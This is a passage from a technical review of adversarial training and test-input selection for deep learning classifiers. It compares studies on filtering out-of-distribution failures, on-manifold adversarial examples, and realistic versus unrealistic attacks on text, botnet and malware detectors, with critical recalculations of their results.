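| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.4% |
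| CIFAR-10 | Finer version | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.8% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.8% |
| MNIST | Finer version | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.7% |

Berend retrained models on the original training set plus 10,000 failures, a form of static augmentation. One model received random failures, another only on-distribution failures, and a third only out-of-distribution failures. Berend then tested all three on 2,000 failures held out from training. The model retrained on on-distribution failures was 10.05% more accurate than the one retrained on random failures. With only out-of-distribution failures, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

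The second figure must be a fall relative to one of the other retrained models, because the original model misclassified every held-out image and its accuracy on them couldn't fall below zero. The figure shows that the third model learned much less about the held-out failures than another model did. To show that the out-of-distribution failures had damaged the model, Berend would have had to report accuracy on ordinary images before and after retraining.

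Berend also does not say whether the 10.05% is relative or in percentage points. For example, if the random failures gave 60% accuracy, the filtered ones gave either about 66% or about 70%. It is unclear where all the out-of-distribution failures came from. The reductions on MNIST total 1,760, far short of 10,000, so this part of the experiment either used CIFAR-10 alone or included failures from further runs of the tools.

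### What did the held-out failures contain?

Suppose that a model retrained on filtered failures corrects 80% of new on-distribution failures and 30% of out-of-distribution ones, while a model retrained on unfiltered failures corrects 70% and 60%. These invented figures give the following accuracies on held-out sets with different mixes of the two kinds of failure.

| On-distribution share of the held-out set | Filtered | Unfiltered |
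|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |

Which of the two models performs better depends on which failures the test includes, so a developer could honestly report either that filtering helps or that it hurts.

Berend does not give the composition of the 2,000 held-out failures, but describes them as failures that all the frameworks identified. If every tool had to find each one, they all belong to the small set found with the finer measure. On CIFAR-10 the filter reduced that set by only 357, so at least four-fifths of the held-out failures would have been on-distribution. If the phrase instead means that Berend pooled the failures from all the tools, the share on CIFAR-10 would be about half. (Both estimates treat the reductions in the first table as counts of out-of-distribution failures.)

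On the first reading, the test gave the filtered model a strong advantage, because the model retrained on random failures had trained on fewer examples of the kind that dominated the test, and the third model had trained on none. On the second, the 10.05% would be more impressive, because the filtered model would have done best even though half of the test consisted of failures unlike any it had trained on.

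Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) reached the same general result in an earlier and much larger study, *Cats are not fish*, which covered 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They compared five out-of-distribution detectors and used the best one to sort the failures produced by eight kinds of image change and six testing criteria. Some changes and criteria produced mostly out-of-distribution images, and others mostly in-distribution ones. A developer can therefore influence the mix of failures before applying any filter by choosing a different tool.

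Berend and colleagues report that taking the distribution into account gave results up to 21.5% better than ignoring it. This is a maximum over many configurations, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain. As with the later figure, if the held-out failures passed through the filter that selected the training failures, some of the advantage comes from matching the training set to the test.

### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

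A detector with a cut-off treats all inputs below it alike, whether they are very common or only just acceptable. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* and add that generative models compress images, so they tend to lose the fine pixel noise that a tester would want to judge.

Their method handles features and pixels separately:

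1. A variational autoencoder estimates how common each training image's features are.
2. A second score predicts how easily the classifier will fail near that image.
3. The method picks seeds that are both common and likely to fail.
4. Around each seed, a genetic algorithm makes altered copies, keeps the best ones and combines them. It switches between two measures of fitness so that the result fools the classifier while the change stays hard to see.

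The search stays within a distance r of the seed. Huang and colleagues choose r for each dataset so that images with different true labels are at least 2r apart. An altered image is then never closer to an image of another class than to its seed, which makes it safer to keep the seed's label. This helps guard against the label noise that Dong and colleagues described, and a filter based only on resemblance doesn't provide this safeguard.

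Huang and colleagues report that models became more robust after they had "fixed" the failures that this method found, and that the improvement was greater than with methods that ignore the distribution or consider only one level of it. They define overall robustness as

R = sum over regions η of p(η) · R(η)

where p(η) is the probability that an input falls in region η, and R(η) is the proportion of inputs there that the classifier labels correctly. In their experiments they approximate R by running an attack around each image in a validation set and giving more weight to the results for common images.

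Weighting robustness by input density can change which model scores higher. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in a dense region and 10% in a sparse one. Model A has a robustness of 0.9 in the dense region and 0.4 in the sparse one, and model B has 0.8 in both. On the weighted measure, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.80. If both regions count equally, A scores 0.65 and B still scores 0.80. A method that takes its seeds from dense regions will tend to produce models like A, which will tend to score higher on the weighted measure.

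That preference suits a developer who wants fewer failures in normal use, as long as the training data still matches that use.

### Choosing inputs because they are surprising

Other researchers start from the opposite idea: a test that resembles the training data is likely to repeat something the model already handles. Kim, Feldt and Yoo gave this idea a measure in 2019, which they called surprise adequacy. It compares the activity of the network's neurons on a new input with their activity on the training data. The distance-based version is

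DSA(x) = dₐ / d_b

To compute the surprise score of an input x, the developer finds the training input a whose activity is closest to that of x within the class the network predicts for x. The score is the distance between x and a (dₐ) divided by the distance from a to the closest training input of any other class (d_b). If d_b is 6, an input with a dₐ of 3 scores 0.5 and one with a dₐ of 9 scores 1.5. Developers who select by surprise take the inputs with the highest scores, so they keep many that a resemblance filter would discard.

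In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this measure alongside four others and random selection. They retrained 71,280 models on three image datasets and two text datasets. For each dataset, they mixed familiar and shifted data in eleven proportions, from entirely familiar to entirely shifted. Each method then chose 1% to 10% of the new data for people to label and the model to learn from. The test set always had the same mix as the new data, so neither kind of input had a built-in advantage.

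The shifted images came from six ordinary changes, such as rotation and brightness, and from FGSM and PGD attacks. The shifted text consisted of customer reviews mixed with film reviews in one dataset and newsgroup posts on unfamiliar subjects in the other. Before retraining, one network correctly classified 98.90% of ordinary MNIST images but only 36.23% of the shifted ones. Two networks scored 0.40% and 6.90% on the unfamiliar newsgroups. Filtering out those posts would have removed the only examples from which the networks could learn the new subjects.

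No selection method was best for every mix of shifted and unshifted data. When more than 70% of the new data was shifted, random selection did best, ahead of surprise adequacy and methods that choose the inputs the model is least certain about. Choosing the most surprising inputs is therefore a poor rule even when most of the data the model will receive is unfamiliar. A likely reason is that extreme inputs represent the new conditions poorly, while a random sample includes typical ones.

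Hu and colleagues also compared retraining on the selected data alone with retraining on the selected data plus the original training set. Including the original data preserved accuracy on the original test set better in 512 of 550 comparisons, while leaving it out gave higher accuracy on the new data in only 153. In the most extreme case, with entirely shifted data and the largest selection, training on the new data alone raised accuracy on that data by 48.46% and lowered it on the original test set by 29.84%. Some of the harm that researchers might attribute to unfamiliar examples may therefore come from leaving out the original data.

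Their own method, DAT, first uses an Outlier Exposure detector to split the new inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones, whereas Berend uses the same detector to discard inputs. DAT then selects the familiar inputs on which the model is least certain and the unfamiliar inputs that best represent the whole unfamiliar group. It improved accuracy by up to five times as much as the other methods on artificial shifts, and by up to 30.09% more on natural ones.

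### Retraining on prioritised adversarial examples

Recent evidence on adversarial examples is harder to interpret. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, propose a way to choose which adversarial examples to run when each run takes substantial resources. They train a small network to imitate the tested model, make many slightly damaged copies of that network, and prioritize examples for which the copies' outputs change. They compared this method with nine others, including random selection, distance-based surprise adequacy and a kernel density estimate of the tested model's last-hidden-layer activations.

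The result's meaning for a resemblance filter depends on whether the density baseline selects low-density or high-density inputs first. Rahman and Eisty explain that the density and surprise methods pick inputs according to how much they differ from the training data. This suggests that the baseline selects low-density inputs first, which is the reverse of filtering by resemblance. However, they don't specify the order for density, saying only that they sorted each baseline's scores in ascending or descending order as required.

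Their own results could mean that the rankings were accidentally reversed. Unfamiliar inputs should fail more often than familiar ones, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the inputs ranked highest by density and by surprise revealed fewer failures than a random selection. On a scale where 1 is the most failures a selection could reveal, the density baseline scored between 0.03 and 0.52. The same table has two values above 1, which the definition rules out, so its figures should be treated with some caution in any case.

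To measure the benefit of retraining, Rahman and Eisty set aside a random 10% of the adversarial images and let each method choose retraining images from the other 90%. They used two attacks, FGSM and JSMA (which changes the pixels that most influence the output), on two kinds of network, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives the average change in accuracy on the images set aside, in percentage points, calculated from their 24 sets of results.

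| Selection method | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation coverage | +11.7 | +16.1 | +13.9 |
| Random | +9.2 | +14.1 | +11.7 |
| Density estimate | +3.8 | +15.2 | +9.5 |
| Rahman and Eisty's method | +13.1 | +4.6 | +8.8 |
| Distance-based surprise | −0.9 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The averages don't support Rahman and Eisty's conclusion that their method improves accuracy more consistently than the baselines. Random selection did better overall, and on MNIST their method lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 under FGSM in all three versions they tried. The density baseline beat random selection in 11 of the 24 comparisons, about what chance would give. The 24 results aren't fully independent, because they come from eight combinations of dataset, network and attack, each repeated with three ways of damaging the copies.

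If density and surprise both rank unfamiliar inputs first, the gap between +9.5 and +0.8 suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine how useful an example is for retraining. Whether an example reveals a failure doesn't determine it either. For VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST under FGSM, the density baseline found almost no failures, yet retraining on its selection raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Evidently, examples the model already classifies correctly can still help it handle altered images.

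The evaluation set favours random selection here, much as Berend's may have favoured the filter. It is a random sample of the same adversarial images, so a random training selection resembles it more closely than a deliberate one does. It also contains only images made by the attack that supplied the training examples. Rahman and Eisty do not report how retraining affected accuracy on unaltered images.

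### Unfamiliar inputs and invalid inputs

The findings are easier to reconcile if unfamiliar inputs are distinguished from invalid ones. An input is unfamiliar if the training data contains little like it, and invalid, in Riccio and Tonella's sense, if nobody could confidently give it one of the model's labels. A student's loan application is unfamiliar to a lender that has never served students, but it has a real outcome that can be used to label it. A record of a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job is both unfamiliar and invalid, because there is no outcome from which to label it.

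Adding the student's application to the training set extends the range of cases the model has learned from, while adding the impossible record forces the model to fit an arbitrary answer. Both examples would probably score badly on resemblance to the training data.

A detector's score can miss the difference between foreign images and altered images that still have a correct label. Hu and colleagues trained an Outlier Exposure detector for Fashion-MNIST, using handwritten digits as the examples of foreign data. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far its scores on other sets differed from its scores on the training images. The difference was 0.44 for digits, which have no correct label among types of clothing, and 0.62 for brightened images of clothes, which people would normally still recognise. For six of the eight kinds of altered clothing images, the difference was larger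 than for the digits.

Whether a filter helps then depends on what it rejects. Suppose that each valid example is worth one unit of improvement and each invalid one costs c units. If a fraction v of the rejected examples is valid, adding them all would change the total by v − c(1 − v) per example, so the filter helps only when

v < c / (1 + c)

The filter helps if fewer than half of the rejected examples are valid when c = 1, or fewer than 80% when c = 4. Real examples don't have fixed values like these, but the formula shows why no single result can establish whether the filter helps for every tool and dataset.

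Most of Berend's rejected failures on CIFAR-10 came from a search guided by simple neuron coverage, which may have altered some images beyond recognition. If so, v was low and it was correct to filter them out. Hu and colleagues used common image changes with preset strengths, as well as real text, so v was probably high and a filter would have discarded useful data. In Riccio and Tonella's study, whenever the human assessors agreed about an MNIST image that the automatic validators had rejected, they judged it valid. For those images v was 1, and filtering them out would have been a loss at any value of c, provided that their labels were also correct.

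An experiment could test this explanation. People would first judge whether each failure is valid and what its label should be. Developers would then retrain separate models on equal numbers of familiar valid, unfamiliar valid or unfamiliar invalid failures, adding the original training data each time. They would test each model on ordinary images and on new valid failures, both familiar and unfamiliar. If the explanation is right, the unfamiliar valid examples should improve accuracy on unfamiliar test images the most, and the invalid ones should lower accuracy on ordinary images or leave it unchanged.

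## Do on-distribution examples protect against ordinary attacks?

A resemblance filter may help a classifier with new failures of the kind that testing tools find, but an attacker using PGD can send inputs that don't look like the training data. The most direct evidence on protection against such attacks comes from image classifiers trained entirely on adversarial examples from the data manifold. These classifiers became more accurate on ordinary images but remained almost defenceless against PGD.

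### Adversarial training in latent space

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele adapted online adversarial training so that every training example stays on the manifold. The attack changes the latent vector zₙ of each training image, and a decoder, dec, turns the result back into an image:

min over θ of sum over n of [ max over ζ of L(θ, dec(zₙ + ζ), yₙ) ]

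Here ζ is the change to the latent vector, and none of its components may exceed 0.3 in size. Such a change might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas the changes from a pixel attack look like random noise.

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. The letter, typeface and transformation settings completely determine the image, so the program that draws it is a perfect decoder. For the other datasets, they had to learn the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN for each class of handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA).

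They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and measured test error, the success rate of on-manifold attacks, and the success rate of ordinary attacks with ε = 0.3. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack causes the network to misclassify.

Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. On FONTS, on-manifold training reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images, and the benefit remained with a learned decoder. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs approximated the data less well. Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a generative model by searching for the most damaging combination of shift, shear, scale and rotation, which helped more than applying random transformations.

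Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often at every level of test error. For simple fully connected networks, their success rate stayed close to 100% however well the network generalised. Only training on ordinary adversarial examples reduced it. A small improvement might not show up in a success rate that close to its maximum, but Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the change an attack needed on CelebA and reached the same conclusion.

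The experiments used a separate VAE-GAN for each class so that the attack couldn't turn a 5 into a 6. With one VAE-GAN for all classes, the altered images crossed class boundaries too often, even with the latent change limited to 0.1. In that setup, on-manifold training gave slightly higher test error than ordinary training.

### Why did better generalisation not help?

A classifier that generalises well has a low loss nearly everywhere on the manifold. If the loss is constant there, its gradient must point at right angles to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues give this as the reason gradient attacks leave the manifold. Better generalisation flattens the loss along the manifold but does not limit how steeply it rises in other directions.

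In an invented example, a logistic classifier separates handwritten 5s from 6s, and 200 pixels near the border are black, with the value 0, in every training image. The gradient for each weight is (p − y) times the value of its pixel, which is 0 for these pixels. Training therefore leaves their weights at their random starting values, unless the developer also penalises large weights. Suppose these weights average 0.05 in size and half of them are negative. An attack with ε = 0.3 can brighten the 100 pixels with negative weights and lower the score by

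100 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5

An image with a score of 1 drops to −0.5, and the probability of its correct class falls from 0.73 to 0.38.

Neither more training images nor on-manifold adversarial examples would remove this weakness, because both have black borders. Ordinary adversarial examples have bright border pixels and correct labels, so training on them pulls the harmful weights on those pixels towards zero.

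If accuracy and robustness inherently conflicted, on-manifold training might reduce robustness as it improved accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that they do conflict, using data with two kinds of feature. In a simplified version, the first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 90% of the time. The second is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 3 for one label and −3 for the other. An attacker who can move the second feature by 6 can make a typical example of one class look like a typical example of the other.

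Stutz and colleagues object that this attack changes the true label. Suppose the first feature is −1 and the attacker moves the second from 3 to −3. The odds are then almost 600 million to one that the true label is −1, so a classifier that answers −1 is right and the attack has not exposed an error.

In their own experiments, ordinary adversarial training usually did reduce accuracy, but adversarially trained networks matched the accuracy of normally trained networks when given 1.5 to 2 times as many training images.

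### What does each kind of example contribute?

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of adversarial example, using images much more detailed than letters or digits. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic images, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then replaced each photograph with the most similar image they could get StyleGAN to generate. The resulting 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images lie exactly on the generator's manifold.

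Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), adds the losses from two attacks:

min over θ of sum over n of [ max over δ of L(θ, g(wₙ) + δ, yₙ) + max over λ of L(θ, g(wₙ + λ), yₙ) ]

Here g is the generator and wₙ is the latent vector of image n. The first attack changes each pixel by at most 4/255, and the second changes each component of the latent vector by at most 0.02. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier labelled correctly.

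| Adversarial examples used in training | Clean images | Under PGD | Under on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On-manifold | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Nearly all the robustness to PGD came from training on ordinary adversarial examples. On-manifold examples accounted for the gain in clean accuracy and most of the robustness to on-manifold attacks. Adding them to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4.65 percentage points but lowered accuracy under PGD by about one point.

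Under single-step FGSM, the classifier trained only on on-manifold examples labelled 21.68% of images correctly, compared with 2.59% after ordinary training. Most of this apparent protection disappeared when the attacker took 50 steps, so testing only with the weaker single-step attack would have been misleading.

Lin and colleagues also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Adding on-manifold examples to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17% and lowered accuracy under the ordinary PGD attack from 46.06% to 42.57%. On-manifold examples made a robust classifier more accurate on clean images, but did not increase its resistance to PGD with either method.

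On-distribution examples did help against several attacks that none of the classifiers had trained on. Some add fog or snow in the pattern that does the most damage. Others distort the image, add striped noise (Gabor) or alter its JPEG compression. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks limit the combined size of all the pixel changes instead of the largest single change.

| Attack | Ordinary examples | On-manifold examples | Both |
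|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76 | 22.39 | 31.78 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 28.38 | 51.19 |
| Elastic distortion | 50.32 | 48.74 | 56.09 |
| Gabor noise | 50.43 | 5.19 | 51.61 |
| JPEG | 10.23 | 0.49 | 14.31 |
| ℓ2 | 41.98 | 5.92 | 51.36 |
| ℓ1 | 21.21 | 14.67 | 29.68 |

Training on both on-manifold and ordinary adversarial examples gave the highest accuracy in every row, on average 6.5 points above training on ordinary ones alone. On-manifold examples alone beat ordinary ones only against fog, so they were mainly useful here when added to ordinary adversarial training.

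Results were similar when Lin and colleagues tested the classifiers on the original photographs, which need not lie on StyleGAN's manifold. DMAT had a clean accuracy of 74.72%, compared with 71.08% for ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 2.69 points lower. The ℓ1 results for all four adversarially trained classifiers match those on the generated images to two decimal places, so that column may be a copying error. Each setting has only one result, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

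Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, report a more favourable result for synthetic points near the data. They mix several training points z₁ to zₚ:

x̃ = γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₚzₚ

The weights γ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The attack searches for the mixture at which the network most distorts the relationships between nearby points, and training then reduces this distortion. Tran and colleagues report significantly better robustness to adversarial examples and slightly better accuracy. But a mixture of two images looks like a double exposure, so some of the added robustness may come from training on images off the manifold. In the example of the 5s and 6s, mixing would also leave the border pixels black, so it would not correct the weights on those pixels.

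### Attacking generated images during training

On-manifold training uses a generative model to make the adversarial changes. Developers can also use a generative model to get more images to attack. A diffusion model generates new, ordinary images of each class, and online adversarial training then runs PGD on them as it does on real photographs. The min-max formula is unchanged, except that x comes from a mixture of real and generated images.

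The generated image should be on-distribution, but the altered version that the classifier trains on usually isn't. Any improvement in robustness from training on these altered images shows that having more starting images helps, but not that developers should discard adversarial examples that look unlike the training data.

Stutz and colleagues measured how much extra data was needed to offset the loss of accuracy on small images of letters. If the same ratio held for photographs, which it may not, a developer with 50,000 of them would need 25,000 to 50,000 more. A generator could supply these if its images were varied and correctly labelled.

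The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still failed on about a quarter of test images under attack.

### What do the 2026 results add?

Stutz and colleagues used small networks and simple images, and larger models trained on more varied data might be less fragile. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images paired with text, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. They generated images that, by CLIP's score, matched a chosen phrase about twice as strongly as natural images usually do, and measured how many dimensions these images occupied.

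At CIFAR-10's resolution, the images generated for "a photo of a cat" occupied about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas real cat images occupied about 10. At CLIP's normal resolution, the generated images occupied more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues could not distinguish the result for a phrase made of random letters from the results for meaningful phrases. Training on a very large set of natural images had evidently done little to stop CLIP from matching phrases to images that nobody would associate with them.

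To connect dimensions with fragility, they calculated the expected squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions:

(D − d) / 6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. If R is large enough for the second term to be zero, then with D = 3,072 the result is about 509 for 20 dimensions and 470 for 250. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks in their study had about 250 dimensions per class, so in this model, random points are almost as far from the networks' classes as from those of natural images. Attacks on these networks still often succeed, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, at least in this simplified model.

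In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to protect against typical changes instead of the worst one. They measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier withstands a random change drawn from a stated distribution around the image. Their method, PAT, generates training examples by following a noisy gradient that pushes each example towards higher loss but also pulls it towards the original image. It does not score examples for resemblance to the training set as a whole. The table compares PAT with PGD training on two of the four combinations of dataset and network they tested. The last column uses their largest random changes.

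| Dataset and network | Training | Clean images | Under PGD | Under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 77.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 80.62 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 58.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PAT | 49.95 | 17.26 | 67.12 |

PAT did better against random changes but much worse under PGD, where it lost 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues call this loss "nominal", but a developer who expects deliberate attacks should not accept it. It might be acceptable to a developer worried about camera noise.

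They attribute the gain against random changes partly to giving less weight to extreme examples. The weight is proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the example's loss, and they suggest β = 0.001. With that value the weights hardly differ, since an example with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Removing the weights from PAT lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD only from 32.53% to 32.15%. The way PAT generates its examples therefore explains far more of its lost accuracy under PGD than the weighting does.

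### Can unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks?

Outside image classification, many attackers have to produce plausible inputs. Disguised malware still has to run, and an abusive message has to remain readable. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects models against realistic ones. This is the reverse of asking whether on-manifold training protects against PGD, but it also tests how much realism matters.

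They call an example "realistic" if it obeys the rules of its domain, such as the rule that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. A realistic example need not be on-distribution, since a working program can be realistic without resembling any program in the training data.

The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, under a realistic attack. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, FENCE alters the recorded features of network traffic, and AIMED modifies Windows program files.

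| Data | Test attack | Original model | After unrealistic examples | After realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

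#### Text classification

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for one round on ordinary text and four rounds on adversarial text. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones, turning "poorly" into "faintly". A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.31% of the successful TextFooler examples.

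Training on DeepWordBug examples gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement against PWWS attacks that training on TextFooler examples gave. Quadrupling the number of DeepWordBug examples did not close the gap. TextFooler's advantage may come more from its similarity to PWWS than from its realism, because both attacks replace words while DeepWordBug changes characters. Training on realistic typing errors, or on nonsensical word replacements, would help separate the two explanations.

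Training on adversarial examples sometimes lowered clean accuracy noticeably, though Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the effect as negligible. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on film reviews after training with TextFooler and by 3.9 points on tweets after training with DeepWordBug.

#### Botnet detection

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. For the botnet experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues used online adversarial training, with PGD as the unrealistic attack. None of PGD's examples followed the rules for network traffic, while all of FENCE's did. The results table gives 100% accuracy under FENCE for both kinds of training, although the discussion gives slightly lower figures.

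PGD training also preserved more of the detector's ordinary performance than FENCE training did. On Virut, the ROC score fell from 79.96 to 78.75 with PGD training, but to 71.91 with FENCE training.

These perfect scores are less informative than they seem. The attack modifies only botnet traffic, so a detector that labelled everything as botnet traffic would also score 100%. The ROC score can't rule this out, since it doesn't depend on the threshold the detector uses to separate botnet from normal traffic. To judge how useful the hardened detectors were, one would also need to know how often they flagged normal traffic.

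#### Malware detection

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used static augmentation, retraining a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on adversarial examples made from 1,500 malware files. Only AIMED's examples made a clear difference, raising accuracy against AIMED attacks from 76.25% to 95.24%. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help.

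Results for MoEvA2, another attack the researchers tested, show that satisfying written rules may not be enough to make examples useful for retraining. All its examples satisfied the researchers' rules for program files, such as keeping the total number of imported functions consistent with the individual entries, but there was no guarantee that a real file with those features existed. Retraining on these examples gave 75.75% accuracy under AIMED, slightly below the original model's accuracy. A filter that checks whether a record is internally consistent could likewise keep examples that don't help a model resist the attack its developer expects.

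PGD may have done poorly partly because of how Dyrmishi and colleagues generated its examples. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest does not provide, so they attacked a separate neural network instead. The resulting examples may have targeted weaknesses that the random forest didn't have.

### Direction, size and the features that change

To explain the differences between domains, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that realistic and unrealistic attacks made to the same input. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is near 1 when both push the input in the same direction. They also defined aggressiveness as

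D(x, x′) / D(x, x*)

where x′ is the adversarial example, x* is the closest correctly classified real example of the class the attacker wants, and D is the distance between two inputs. If a rejected loan applicant is 0.2 from the nearest approved one and an attack moves the applicant by 0.1, its aggressiveness is 0.5.

On the botnet data, the average cosine similarity between PGD's changes and FENCE's was 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, while FENCE changed few. But both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often exploit. Although PGD's examples were unrealistic as a whole, training on them still reduced the detector's weakness that FENCE used.

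On the malware data, all three unrealistic attacks had a similarity to AIMED of only 0.39. AIMED regularly changed features for imported functions, while MoEvA2 mostly changed features for byte frequencies. The unrealistic attacks had an average aggressiveness of 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 42.26 for AIMED. The table of aggressiveness figures probably contains an error, because it gives MoEvA2 a standard deviation of 629.34 around a mean of 0.02 and AIMED a standard deviation of 0. If the larger figure belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files may account for much of its high average.

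Direction and size explain the text results less well. DeepWordBug's similarity to TextFooler was 0.89 on film reviews, about the same as PGD's similarity to FENCE on Neris. DeepWordBug was about as aggressive as TextFooler, whereas FENCE was four times as aggressive as PGD on Neris. By these two measures, DeepWordBug should have protected at least as well as PGD, but it gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more varied. On positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's in the model's internal representation.

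The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three domains with different models and training procedures. Dyrmishi and colleagues also proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new attacks. It suggests that developers should compare candidate training examples with known attacks as well as with the training data. An impossible traffic record that changes a feature attackers also change may be more useful than a consistent malware record that changes other features.

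This comparison is worthwhile because realistic examples can be slow to generate. At the average speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues report, AIMED takes about 19 hours to generate 1,500 examples, while PGD takes three seconds. They propose using a few realistic examples, perhaps captured from earlier attacks, to steer a fast attack such as PGD in the same direction.

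## Does the retrained model resist only the attack it was trained on?

Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that retraining works best when the training examples change the same features as the attack used in the test. A model could therefore do well in such a test and have learned little that carries over to other attacks. Every adversarial example depends on an original input, an attack and the model under attack, and a retrained model can fit any of these too closely:

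- If the examples target an old version of the model, the new version may handle them well but fail on examples that an attacker makes against the new version.
- If the examples all come from one attack, the model may resist that attack while remaining open to others. This is attack overfitting.
- If training continues for too long, the model may keep improving on attacked training inputs while its robust accuracy on test inputs falls. This is robust overfitting.

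To detect these failures, a developer has to generate new adversarial examples against the finished model, test it with attacks not used in training, and track robust accuracy on held-out inputs during training. All three tests are needed because a model can pass one and fail the others.

### Examples made against an old model

In static augmentation, the attack's changes follow a pattern set by the frozen model's weights and each record's true label. A new model can learn to recognise that pattern, which is much easier than learning to resist attacks in general.

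Suppose a classifier predicts who has a high income, and one column, capital losses, is 0 for nearly everyone. The frozen classifier gives this column a small positive weight, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the column to −0.1 for high earners and raises it to 0.1 for everyone else. In the altered copies, the column therefore reveals the label. A new classifier that gives it a weight of −40 adds 4 to every altered high earner's score and subtracts 4 from everyone else's. The weight has no effect on nearly all clean records, because the column is 0 there. But an attacker who examines the new classifier will raise a high earner's value to 0.1, which lowers the score by 4. The new classifier scores well on clean records and the old adversarial examples, but it is far more fragile than the frozen one.

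Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a related effect, label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Some of their networks classified single-step adversarial examples more accurately than clean images, because the networks could infer the label from the change the attack made.

Generating new examples at every step does not always make a network resist other attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that online training against a single-step attack can bend the network's loss close to each input, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. The single-step attack then fails on this network, but examples made against other networks still fool it. They therefore added examples made against several fixed networks to the training. This improved resistance to examples transferred from networks the defender had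 not used, although other researchers later reduced the models' accuracy with more elaborate transfer attacks. Examples made against a fixed model can therefore usefully supplement online training, particularly when attackers cannot examine the deployed model.

### Static and online training on census data

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) directly compared static and online training. They tested a logistic classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used Adult Income, a version of the census data with 45,222 complete records.

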